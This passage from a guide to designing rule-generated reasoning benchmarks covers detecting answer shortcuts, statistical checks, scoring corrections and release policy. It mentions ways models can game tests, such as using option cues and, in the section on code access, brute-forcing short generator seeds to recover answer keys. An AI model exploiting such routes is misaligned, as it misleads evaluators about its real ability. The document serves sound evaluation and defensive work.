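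There is little direct evidence about shortcuts inside the problem for current reasoning models. The best comes from *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its latest version includes GPT-5.5, which already has successors. Each item gives a paragraph of premises and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. In true and false items, the statement is the argument's conclusion or its negation, so its content always appears in the paragraph. In uncertain items, the generator took the statement from elsewhere, so its content usually doesn't appear there.

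Chen and colleagues wrote a simple rule that answers "uncertain" when the statement's content is missing from the paragraph and otherwise uses the negating phrases to choose between "true" and "false". The rule scored 79.6% with access to the generator's own symbols, beating seven of the ten models they tested, and 71.8% from the text alone. Finding such a shortcut requires no training, because "uncertain" is an obvious guess about something the paragraph never mentions.

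They then looked at the models' accuracy on the items that the rule gets wrong:

| | All items | Items the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 66.2% |
| People | 73.0% | 77.8% |

It is hard to tell how much of each drop came from the shortcut, because the mix of answers also changes. About 91% of the items that the rule gets wrong have true or false as the answer, and every model did worse on those than on uncertain ones. The different mix alone would lower GPT-5.5's score to about 86%. The remaining three points are within the range of chance for some 210 items. For DeepSeek R1, about ten points remain, but it answered only about 70 such items. So there is some evidence that R1 used the shortcut and very little that GPT-5.5 did. But part of the models' advantage on uncertain items may come from the shortcut,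 in which case correcting for the mix understates the shortcut's effect.

Two changes would repair the generator. The uncertain statements should come from the paragraph, for example from a condition that nothing establishes, and they should be worded like the true and false ones. At present, 94% of the true statements and 99% of the false ones are wrapped in a phrase such as "The claim that ... holds true", compared with 38% of the uncertain ones. With only the first change, a model could still tell uncertain items from the rest with about 85% accuracy from the statement's wording alone.

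*When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) tested reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, in another way. It gave them all the rules of an imaginary world, asked how two things in it were related, and then had them list every rule they had used. The listed rules were mostly relevant, but the models often left out others that the answer required, especially when the problem involved facts away from the direct path between the two things. The models may have skipped steps and found the answer some other way, or they may have used the rules and failed to list them, which is common in written explanations. The result is therefore at most a reason to look more closely at those answers.

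## Testing for shortcuts before release

No builder can list every shortcut in advance, so the practical approach is to search for them with guessers, which are programs or models that lack part of what they need to solve the item. If a guesser still beats chance, the benchmark contains a cue. The tests below are ordered from least to most demanding, and fixing what each one finds before starting the next saves work.

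### Counting keys and trying constant guesses

The easiest test needs only the options and the keys. A program counts how often the key is in each position and how often each value is the key. For numerical options, it should also tally the key's rank by size, its first digit and its number of digits. The builder should repeat the counts for each difficulty level, because too many "true" keys at one level and too many "false" keys at another can cancel out in the total.

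The next tests use two simple guessers. One always gives the same letter or value. The other picks the option with the most common features, which revealed the correct answer in the near-miss sets.

To tell a cue from luck, the builder needs the standard error of a guesser's score. For n items with chance level c, it is

√(c(1 − c) / n)

With 1,000 four-option items, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000) = 0.0137, or 1.37 percentage points. A guesser without a cue scores within two standard errors of 25% about 95% of the time. A score above about 27.7% or below about 22.3% is therefore a warning, provided that the builder planned this one guesser in advance. Low scores matter because a guesser can also use a cue to rule options out. If the largest number is the correct answer in only 15% of items, for example, a guesser can beat 25% by never choosing it.

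A large cue can go undetected in a small set, because the upper limit rises to 31.1% with 200 items. These tests need little compute, so the builder can generate 100,000 items and lower the limit to about 25.3%. However, a set that large can also reveal real cues that are too small to matter. For example, a guesser that scores 25.5% gets only five more items right per 1,000 than chance would give.

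If the correct answer appears in some positions more often than others, the builder can put equal numbers of correct answers in each position. If some answer values are too common, rejection sampling or quotas will even them out. If the most typical option is right too often, the builder needs to redesign the distractors, for example by using the symmetric set.

### Training a small classifier

Each of those guessers uses one cue, but a small classifier can combine many weak cues. Its input is a table with a row for each item and columns for features such as the number of rules, facts, negations and words. For multiple-choice items, the classifier should rate each option separately, using features such as whether the option is longer than the others, and pick the highest-rated one.

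Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained such classifiers on 19 benchmarks, using counts of words and word pairs or measures of readability. They measured success with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

In nine benchmarks, κ was above 0.2, the threshold used for detectable agreement. With four options, a κ of 0.2 corresponds to 40% accuracy, so a builder should act on much smaller values.

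The builder can find the cue by removing one feature at a time and retraining the classifier. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) does this for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A classifier with six features, including length and hedging, reached 68.9% accuracy. Removing the number of negations lowered this to 62.5%, while removing any other feature lowered it by less than one point. The obvious fix is to make negations equally common in right and wrong answers. Removing one feature at a time can miss a strong cue when two features carry the same information, because accuracy stays the same as long as one of them remains.

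The classifier's score is meaningful only on *held-out* items, which it hasn't seen in training. A program that memorizes 1,000 items and their keys scores 100% on them even if the keys are random. To test on every item this way, the builder can split the set into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

With a rule-generated benchmark, it is easier to train on new items generated from other seeds. But Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, point out that separate training data can miss accidental patterns in the released set, so it is worth training on that set as well.

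Related items must stay on the same side of the train-test split. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about one scene together, their classifier's score on VSI-Bench, a benchmark about videos of rooms, fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Part of the higher score had come from recognizing scenes. Separating twin problems that have opposite answers can instead lower the score. A classifier trained on one twin may give the same answer to the other and score well below chance, although neither twin contains a cue.

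The features can also leak the key. "How often 71 is the key in the training items" is a fair feature, but "the distance between this option and the key" is not. Brown and colleagues check for this by shuffling the keys of the held-out items and computing the features again. If any feature changes, it depends on the key.

### Why a trained guesser finds more

A model that hasn't been trained on this benchmark can use only cues it has already learned, such as one option standing out from the rest. A guesser trained on enough of the benchmark's answers can learn its particular patterns, such as correct answers starting with an odd digit or "true" usually being correct when there are 80 rules.

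In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, only the answer options from MMLU-Pro. It scored 23% without training and 41% on held-out questions after training. Random guessing would score 10%.

The difference can change which benchmark looks safer. To compare sets with different numbers of options, Raman and colleagues convert an options-only accuracy A into

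(k × A − 1) / (k − 1)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Most of their untrained models did worse on this scale on MMLU-Pro, with its ten options, than on the original MMLU, with four. Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored 39% on MMLU, which converts to 0.19, while its 41% on MMLU-Pro converts to 0.34. The two papers used different models, but the reversal shows how an untrained guesser can make a change to the options look like an improvement when it has added cues.

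Brown and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with one model, Qwen2-7B. They removed the images from two visual benchmarks and measured the average probability that the model gave to the right option. Without training, the average was 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar. After training, it rose to 39.1% on VSI-Bench but only to 29.5% on MMStar. VSI-Bench writes its questions from templates, and the answer to more than half of its counting questions is 2.

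A tested model can pick up the same regularities by training on the generator's output. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on the original benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

### Hiding part of the item from a strong model

A strong model may find cues that the builder left out of a table of features. The builder first shows the model only the options, in random order, and asks it to choose one. On 1,000 four-option items, the limit for its accuracy is again about 27.7%.

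If the model exceeds it, its written reasoning can help identify the cue. When Balepur and colleagues planted cues such as duplicate options, models mentioned them in their reasoning. Giving GPT-5 Mini more reasoning effort raised its options-only accuracy only slightly, so a high-effort setting may not be necessary.

A low score can also come from a model's bias toward certain options. When Raman and colleagues included "none of the above" among the options and withheld the question, reasoning models picked it 56% of the time, although it was right in only 25% of cases. Some seemed to treat the task as a trick. Testing with several models therefore helps. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues flag shortcuts by a majority vote of three models because single models gave noisier results.

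Even a majority is sometimes right by luck. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two pick the key in

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64

of cases, or about 156 items in 1,000. Individual items that the models get right are places to look for a cue, but only the total shows whether there is one.

Shortcuts often arise because the key and the distractors come from different sources. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) give the example of HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. People wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. A generator can introduce a similar difference in numbers by printing the key as 71 and a distractor as 17.0. Passing every option through the same formatting code prevents this.

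Deleting the items that a guesser gets right is a weaker repair than correcting the generator and drawing new items, which a builder who controls the generator can usually do. GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, is harder for untrained models to answer from the options alone, yet Chandak and colleagues' trained guesser scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. Deletion can also distort the mix of items. Brown and colleagues' hand-written filters removed 85.7% of one kind of direction question and 2.3% of an easier kind.

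Next, the model sees the question without the facts, rules or starting number. A logical item might become "Is Bob green?", and the item about 7 might become "Double it, add 3, reverse the digits", followed by the options. In the second case, the model can work out that the key starts with an odd digit, because doubling a whole number and adding 3 always gives an odd result. For 1,000 true-or-false items split evenly, the accuracy limit is about 53.2%. If the model exceeds the limit, the builder should use the same wording for true and false statements, or choose distractors that the visible steps don't rule out.

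### Comparing multiple choice with free response

For this test, a strong model answers the same items with and without options. Raman and colleagues' measure, E, then shows how much the options help beyond lucky guessing. On 1,000 items, the standard error of E is about 1.6 points for a model that gets 60% without options and 85% with four, or less if the model tends to get the same items right in both formats, so an E above roughly three points is a warning.

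The gap between multiple-choice and free-response results can be large even on well-known problems. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B in both formats on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The two sets of results agreed at only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right only when it was given options.

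Before changing the options, the builder should check that the scorer isn't rejecting correct free responses, since that also raises E. If the scorer is sound and the options-only score was near chance, the model is probably checking the options against the question or using them to learn what form the answer should take. If it is checking the options, the builder can ask a question where checking is no easier than working out the answer, or release the items as free response. If it is using the options to learn the form, stating the required form in the question fixes the problem.

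### Testing items from a second sampling method

The most demanding test needs a second generator for the same kind of problem, for example one that chooses the answer before building the problem instead of after. The transfer failures in the SimpleLogic experiments show why this test is useful.

The builder tests a model on 1,000 items from each method, with the same proof depths and sizes in both sets. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is at most 2.2 points, so a gap of more than about 4.5 points suggests a shortcut. It isn't proof, because one method's problems may be harder in ways that depth and size don't capture. Training a small model on one method's items and testing it on both gives stronger evidence.

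To find the cause, the builder can train a classifier to tell which method made an item. The features the classifier relies on differ between the two sets. The builder can then balance those features, or mix items from both methods and report a separate score for each method.

### When the builder tries many guessers

The 27.7% limit applies to one guesser. If a builder tries 20 independent guessers on a benchmark without cues, each has about a 2.5% chance of exceeding the limit, and the chance that at least one does is

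1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 2.5% by the number of guessers. With 20 guessers, that leaves 0.125% for each and raises the limit to about 29.1%. The correction is stricter than necessary when guessers are similar, such as "pick the longest option" and "pick the option with the most words".

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the warnings, rather than the chance of having any. It uses each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect. The builder sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its place in the order. If an adjusted value is larger than one later in the order, the builder lowers it to the later value. Pacchiardi and colleagues used this correction when testing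 whether 11 families of language models did better on items that the researchers' classifier had predicted correctly. The second-smallest p-value, for OpenAI's models, was 0.0108, which became 0.0108 × 11/2 = 0.059.

With a generator, it is simpler to try any number of guessers, pick the best, and run only that one on 1,000 new items. The original limit then applies.

### What a pass can miss

A guesser that scores at chance excludes only the cues it could have used. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this with pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, makes the second, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). They added a code word to each sentence:

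| Word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each word occurs once with each answer, so neither word alone helps predict the answer. A guesser given only one sentence therefore does no better than chance, but a model given both can still get every item right without understanding either sentence.

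Ordinary data can contain similar cues. On SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, Feng and colleagues' model got 70.1% right from the second sentence alone. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. The shortcut in JustLogic is similar, since a guesser can find it only by comparing the statement with the premises.

A builder can catch some of these cues by giving the small classifier features that connect the parts, such as the number of words the question shares with the rules. The classifier should still lack what it would need to apply the rules.

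### What a failure can't prove

A guesser that beats chance shows that the benchmark has a cue, but not that models use the cue when they have the whole item. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI and a related dataset. They took 600 examples that a simple guesser got right and edited the context so that the answer changed, leaving the sentence with the likely cue as it was. A model that relied only on that sentence would have kept giving the old answer. Their RoBERTa models, trained on the original data, got about 74% of the edited examples right, but only 42% of those where the answer changed from "neutral" to "entailment".

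In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a *contrast set* of paired multiple-choice questions with the same options but different answers. In one pair, the first question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the second asks what increases moisture. Both offer the options "the sun" and "rain". As with twin problems, a model that ignores the difference between the questions gets exactly one of the two right.

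To find the pairs, they searched 7,611 questions from six commonsense datasets for cases where each question's correct answer matched one of the other's wrong options. This produced 820 two-option questions. They tested 12 models from now-old families such as LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Many beat chance on the original questions when shown only the options. But when shown the questions too, the models ranked almost the same on the contrast set as on the original data. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt. This means only about three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

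Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models' high ranks weren't mainly due to shortcuts in the options. That's reasonable for ranks, but it doesn't extend to scores. If a cue adds ten points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same but all the scores are too high.

Later evidence is mixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues found moderate evidence that models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on items that simple features predicted, but those items may also have been easier. In *BenchMarker*, models were much more accurate in the normal format on items they could answer from the options alone. But when Balepur and colleagues took into account how the models had succeeded, accuracy was slightly lower on the items with shortcuts than on the rest. For reasoning models, the best reason for concern is still Raman and colleagues' evidence that these models use the options,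 though often together with the question.

A generator can make contrast pairs without searching for them. In the running example, starting with 7 gives 71 and starting with 34 gives 17. Both items can have the options 71 and 17, and in each the wrong option is the result a model gets if it skips reversing the digits. The 45 starting numbers include ten such pairs. If a strong model does much worse on these pairs than on ordinary two-option items of the same difficulty, it is probably using a cue. The builder should remove a substantial cue even if current models don't use it, because later ones may.

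### A release checklist

The diagnostic checklist from Sileo and colleagues treats two results as warnings: answers that vary too little, and guessers that beat chance by a substantial margin using only label frequencies, words, length or formatting. Their remedies are to rebalance the answers, remove the cue or discard that version of the task. The automatic check that comes with each of their generators doesn't test for shortcuts, so a builder who uses the library has to do it separately. A short list for any rule-generated benchmark would be:

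1. **Labels:** Compare the best constant guess with chance, for each task and difficulty level.
2. **Words:** Train a classifier on word counts and test it on held-out items, keeping related items together.
3. **Length:** Repeat this with only the lengths of the problem and its options, and the numbers of facts and rules.
4. **Formatting:** Repeat it with only punctuation, capital letters, decimal places and line breaks.
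5. **Missing parts:** Run both a trained and an untrained model on the options alone and on the question alone.
6. **Formats and samplers:** Compare multiple choice with free response, and the main generator with a second one if there is one.
7. **Confirmation:** Rerun the best guesser on new items before deciding that a cue is real.
8. **Repairs:** After any change to the generator, start again from the first test, because removing one cue can create another.
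9. **Publication:** Release the guessers' scores and code with the benchmark, including the tests that found nothing.

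## Reading the scores and keeping the benchmark useful

Once a benchmark has passed these tests, the builder can run models on it. The raw percentages are easy to misread because a model that guesses on every five-option question scores about 20%. A score of 60% is therefore less impressive than it looks.

### Correcting for guessing

The usual correction is the formula for Cohen's kappa, with 1/k as the chance level:

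(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where p is the accuracy. For 60% on five options, this gives (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5, or 50%.

The formula assumes that a model either solves an item or picks uniformly at random. With five options, a model that solves half the items and guesses the rest scores 50% + 50%/5 = 60% on average, and the formula corrects this to 50%.

The assumption fails when a model can eliminate some of the options. Suppose it solves 40% of the items and narrows the rest to two options each. Guessing between the two brings its accuracy to 40% + 30% = 70%, which the formula corrects only to 62.5%. Error-based distractors can instead make the corrected score too low. If a model solves 40% of the items and always finds its own wrong answer among the options on the rest, it never guesses, but the formula still lowers its score from 40% to 25%.

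The correction is most useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. If every item on a test has the same number of options, it doesn't change the ranking of the models. It also increases the standard error, from 1.5 to 1.9 points for a model with 60% accuracy on 1,000 five-option items.

If the options contain a cue, chance level is the wrong baseline. With the error-based options for the item about 7, a guesser who knew only that every key starts with an odd digit averaged 75%. For a model that scores 80% on such items, the usual correction for guessing, which uses a baseline of 1/k, gives 73%, but a baseline of 75% gives 20%. The lower figure assumes that the model uses the cue whenever it can't solve an item, which may not be true. A free-response test has no options, so its scores don't need this correction.

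### Why one version of each problem is not enough

Suppose a benchmark has one item from each of 100 templates, and a model scores 82%. The model may solve 82 of the templates whatever numbers they contain and always fail the other 18, perhaps because it lacks a skill they require. Or it may get every template right about 82% of the time, perhaps because it makes occasional slips. The builder needs several versions of each problem to tell these patterns apart.

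In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made such versions of 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems. They replaced the names and numbers with variables, added conditions (for example, that the answer must be a whole number), and generated 50 versions of each question. They then tested 25 models, all of them old by now, on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma2-9B's accuracy varied by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Most models also did better on the original questions than on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the training data, and that the models were imitating reasoning steps they had seen before.

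The spread is weaker evidence than it seems. For a model that is right 82% of the time, the standard error on 100 questions is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100) = 3.8 points

and the best and worst of 50 sets typically lie about 4.5 standard errors apart. Chance alone therefore predicts a gap of about 17 points, slightly more than Phi-3.5-mini's. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes this argument with confidence intervals and also finds less variation than chance predicts. The likely reason is that some templates are easier than others. A template that the model always solves adds nothing to the variation between sets.

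The drop from the original questions also has another possible explanation, which is that the new versions contain larger numbers. In one template, the original question has 62 toys, but the generator draws a total between 100 and 500. From Phi-3.5-mini's error rate in simple addition, ICLR Blogposts estimates that the larger numbers would cost it 4.5 points on that template. Its overall drop was 5.9 points. One template can't settle the matter, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers are larger across the whole set. They retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight. Taking the size of the numbers into account removed the significance for four of those. (A drop that isn't significant may still be real, since 100 templates is a small sample.)

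Długosz and colleagues also avoided the common mistake of treating 5,000 answers as 5,000 independent results. If a model gets either all or none of a template's versions right, the 5,000 answers contain no more information than 100 answers, one per template, and the standard error at 82% accuracy is 3.8 points instead of 0.5. To allow for this, a program can draw 100 templates at random, with repeats, and compute the score from all their versions. After 2,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the scores give a confidence interval. Adding templates usually narrows the interval more than adding versions.

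Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most dramatic result by adding one distracting premise to each question, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new test from March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus wrote the added premises, and accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed the 945 usable questions, it classified the premise as irrelevant in only 117. One of the rejected premises gave last month's price for an item, which a solver might reasonably think it should use. On those 117 questions, accuracy fell by zero to two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

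This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop in the new test. It is weaker evidence about the original study, because Mirzadeh and colleagues never released their questions. The filter also relied on a model to judge what is relevant, so it may have favored premises that are easy for models to ignore. When a second model did the filtering, it kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the drop still wasn't significant.

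### Requiring every answer to be right

A builder who has several versions of each problem can also measure how often a model gets all of them right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, has 544 prompts in families of four closely related questions. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in each of four attempts, or 16 answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

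The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but, on average, only 85.8% of whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% of families, while Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%.

If mistakes were independent, a model with 97% accuracy on single attempts would get every attempt in a family right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The leading models did much better, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception. The models therefore seem to have specific weaknesses as well as making occasional random errors.

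The prompts are only partly rule-generated, because people wrote the original question for each family. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and they wanted failures to look absurd for such capable models. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions in general. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on these questions in a single attempt.

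A rule-generated benchmark can use the same measure without selecting questions that models fail. For example, a family could combine two starting numbers, 7 and 9, with two wordings, "double it" and "multiply it by 2", to make four questions. The builder should report the number of attempts, because more attempts can lower the score but never raise it. The answer keys also have to be very reliable. If 1% of them are wrong at random, about 4% of four-question families contain a wrong key, and a model that always follows the rules can't get credit for those families.

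### What new seeds protect against

New seeds protect a benchmark against models that have memorized old items, but they protect it less when the generator can produce only a few different items. The item about 7 has only 45 versions, so a model that has seen them all can recall every answer. Stojanovski and colleagues claim that their library eliminates concerns about memorization because no two generated items are identical, but this claim is too strong for small generators.

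New seeds also don't help if a developer has trained a model on the generator's output. This is a realistic concern because many of the best public generators were built for training models. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model on their library's algorithmic tasks, and its accuracy on the algebra tasks rose from 23.8% to 52.9%. Zeng and colleagues trained another small model on all 400 of their generators and raised its average score on six outside benchmarks by 3.4 points. These gains suggest that training on generators can teach skills that carry over to other problems. But if only one of two models has been trained on a benchmark's generator, you can't use their scores on that benchmark to compare their general ability.

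A high score on new puzzles can be misleading if they come from the same generator as the training puzzles. Flamant and colleagues built a zebra-puzzle system from two copies of a small language model, one of which translates the clues for the Z3 solver. After training on generated puzzles, the system solved 93.2% of new puzzles from the same generator but only 64.7% of those in ZebraLogic, which came from a different generator.

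One explanation is that the two sets differ in format, and the system's earlier versions support this:

| Training puzzles | New puzzles from the same generator | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 96.1% | 4.1% |
| Presentation matched to ZebraLogic | 91.3% | 20.5% |
| 11 missing clue types added | 93.2% | 64.7% |

Matching the presentation included describing numbered houses instead of listing people by name. The added clue types make up about 35% of ZebraLogic's clues. Differences in format and clue coverage therefore explain most of the original gap.

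They may also explain much of what remains. ZebraLogic always requires the whole grid, while only 30% of the system's own test puzzles do. In one run, 65% of the failures on ZebraLogic occurred because the model used names that didn't match the ones it had declared to the solver. Since the solver does the deduction, these failures are weak evidence about the model's logic.

But without the added training or the solver, the same small model solved 37.5% of ZebraLogic and only 15.2% of the puzzles from Flamant and colleagues' generator, so ZebraLogic isn't simply the harder test. Training reversed the order, as one would expect if the system had adapted to its own generator. Even the 64.7% probably overstates performance on unfamiliar puzzles, because Flamant and colleagues used ZebraLogic to decide what to add to the training data.

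### What to publish and what to hold back

The builder has to decide how much of the benchmark to release:

| Public | What outsiders can check | What a developer could train on |
|---|---|---|
| Code and test seeds | Everything | The exact test items |
| Code, but not the test seeds | The generator and scorer | Unlimited similar items |
| Code for some rule families | Those families | Similar items from those families |
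| A few sample items | The samples | The samples and imitations of them |

Keeping parts of a benchmark secret makes its defects harder to find. Sileo and colleagues could audit Reasoning Gym and SynLogic because the code was public. GSM-Symbolic did not release its distracting premises, so other researchers had to write their own and still can't say whether the originals were ambiguous.

A reasonable compromise is to release most of the code, keep the test seeds secret until after each round of testing, and hold back some *rule families*, groups of problems that share the same kind of rules. The seeds should be long random numbers, because if they run from 1 to 1,000, anyone with the code can generate every possible test in advance. The builder can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret seed before testing. When the seed becomes public, outsiders can check that the builder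 didn't try several seeds and choose the one that favored a particular model.

Holding back rule families is the best protection against training on the generator. In one set of experiments, Zeng and colleagues reserved 50 of their 400 generators for testing and drew 50 problems from each. In the running example, the public families might double a number, add to it and reverse its digits, while a hidden family sorts the digits or replaces the number with the sum of its digits. A low score on the hidden family doesn't prove that a model has trained on the public ones, because the hidden rules may be harder. The builder should compare the gap between the model's public and hidden scores with the same gap for models known not to have trained on the generator.

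Other benchmarks also keep some questions private. Humanity's First Exam has 112 public prompts and 432 private ones. According to Scale Labs, the builders of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, periodically use a private set of questions to check for overfitting to the public ones. Comparing public and private scores requires many items. If a model scores about 90% on 112 public and 432 private prompts, the standard error of the difference is at least 3.2 points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. A generator can make both sets much larger.

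Private items also stop being fully private when the builder sends them to a company's model, because they pass through that company's computers. The builder can discard the exposed items and generate new ones from new seeds, but the exposed items may also reveal the rules of a hidden family. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results for proprietary models more trustworthy. Until such methods are widely available, a builder should keep a few hidden families unused for later rounds.

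### Letting the model run code

A model that can run code can solve the item about 7 with a short program. The item then tests whether the model can translate the instructions into code rather than carry them out itself. Adding steps makes little difference, because a computer carries out 600 steps as reliably as three.

For this reason, Zeng and colleagues don't let the model use code, though their own programs can check its answers. Humanity's First Exam excludes both code and web search.

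Allowing code can help the builder separate arithmetic from planning. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models whose results changed significantly on GSM-Symbolic to write a Python function instead of a worked answer. With code, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect on accuracy. If a model fails with ordinary text but succeeds with code, it probably set up the problem correctly and made a mistake in the calculation.

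Tools can change scores a lot. On arithmetic problems, Flamant and colleagues raised a small model's accuracy from 36.2% to 96.5% by linking it to a copy with a calculator. A similar link trained without the second copy and its calculator reached only 48.0%, so most of the gain came from adding the copy that could use the tool. But on GSM8K, the linked system scored 39.1%, below the original model's 49.6%. Flamant and colleagues suggest that the link disrupted reasoning the model already did well, and that the calculator added little on GSM8K's easy sums.

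The best practice is to run the same items with and without code and report both scores. The builder should also make sure the model can't reach the generator. If the generator's code is public and the seeds are short, a model could try one seed after another until it reproduces the item, then read off the answer. This would be especially damaging for puzzles that are easy to generate from a solution but hard to solve.

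### When models get nearly everything right

Scores on rule-generated benchmarks go out of date quickly. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treats the ordinary questions as essentially solved by the newer models it tested in March 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% on JustLogic, which leaves more room for improvement. Neither result includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which were available by November 2026. A published score should therefore come with the date, the exact model, the version of the generator, the difficulty settings and the tools the model could use.

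Near the top of the scale, a benchmark also needs many more items to distinguish between models. Distinguishing a score of 60% from one of 70% takes about 180 independent items per model, but distinguishing 99% from 99.5% takes about 2,400. A generator can produce that many, but when scores are this high, a few wrong answer keys can matter more than the difference between the models.

Raising the difficulty is usually a better use of the effort. The builder can add steps or enlarge the puzzles, then repeat the checks for duplicates, uniqueness and shortcuts. Keeping some items at the old settings lets the builder compare new results with earlier ones.

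At some point, longer versions of the same problem stop testing anything new, and the benchmark needs new rules. Google DeepMind is running a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that frontier models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A benchmark builder could turn each such task into a generator and test models on new examples. If the models solve nearly all of these, the original failure was probably a fluke or depended on a detail that the generator didn't reproduce.
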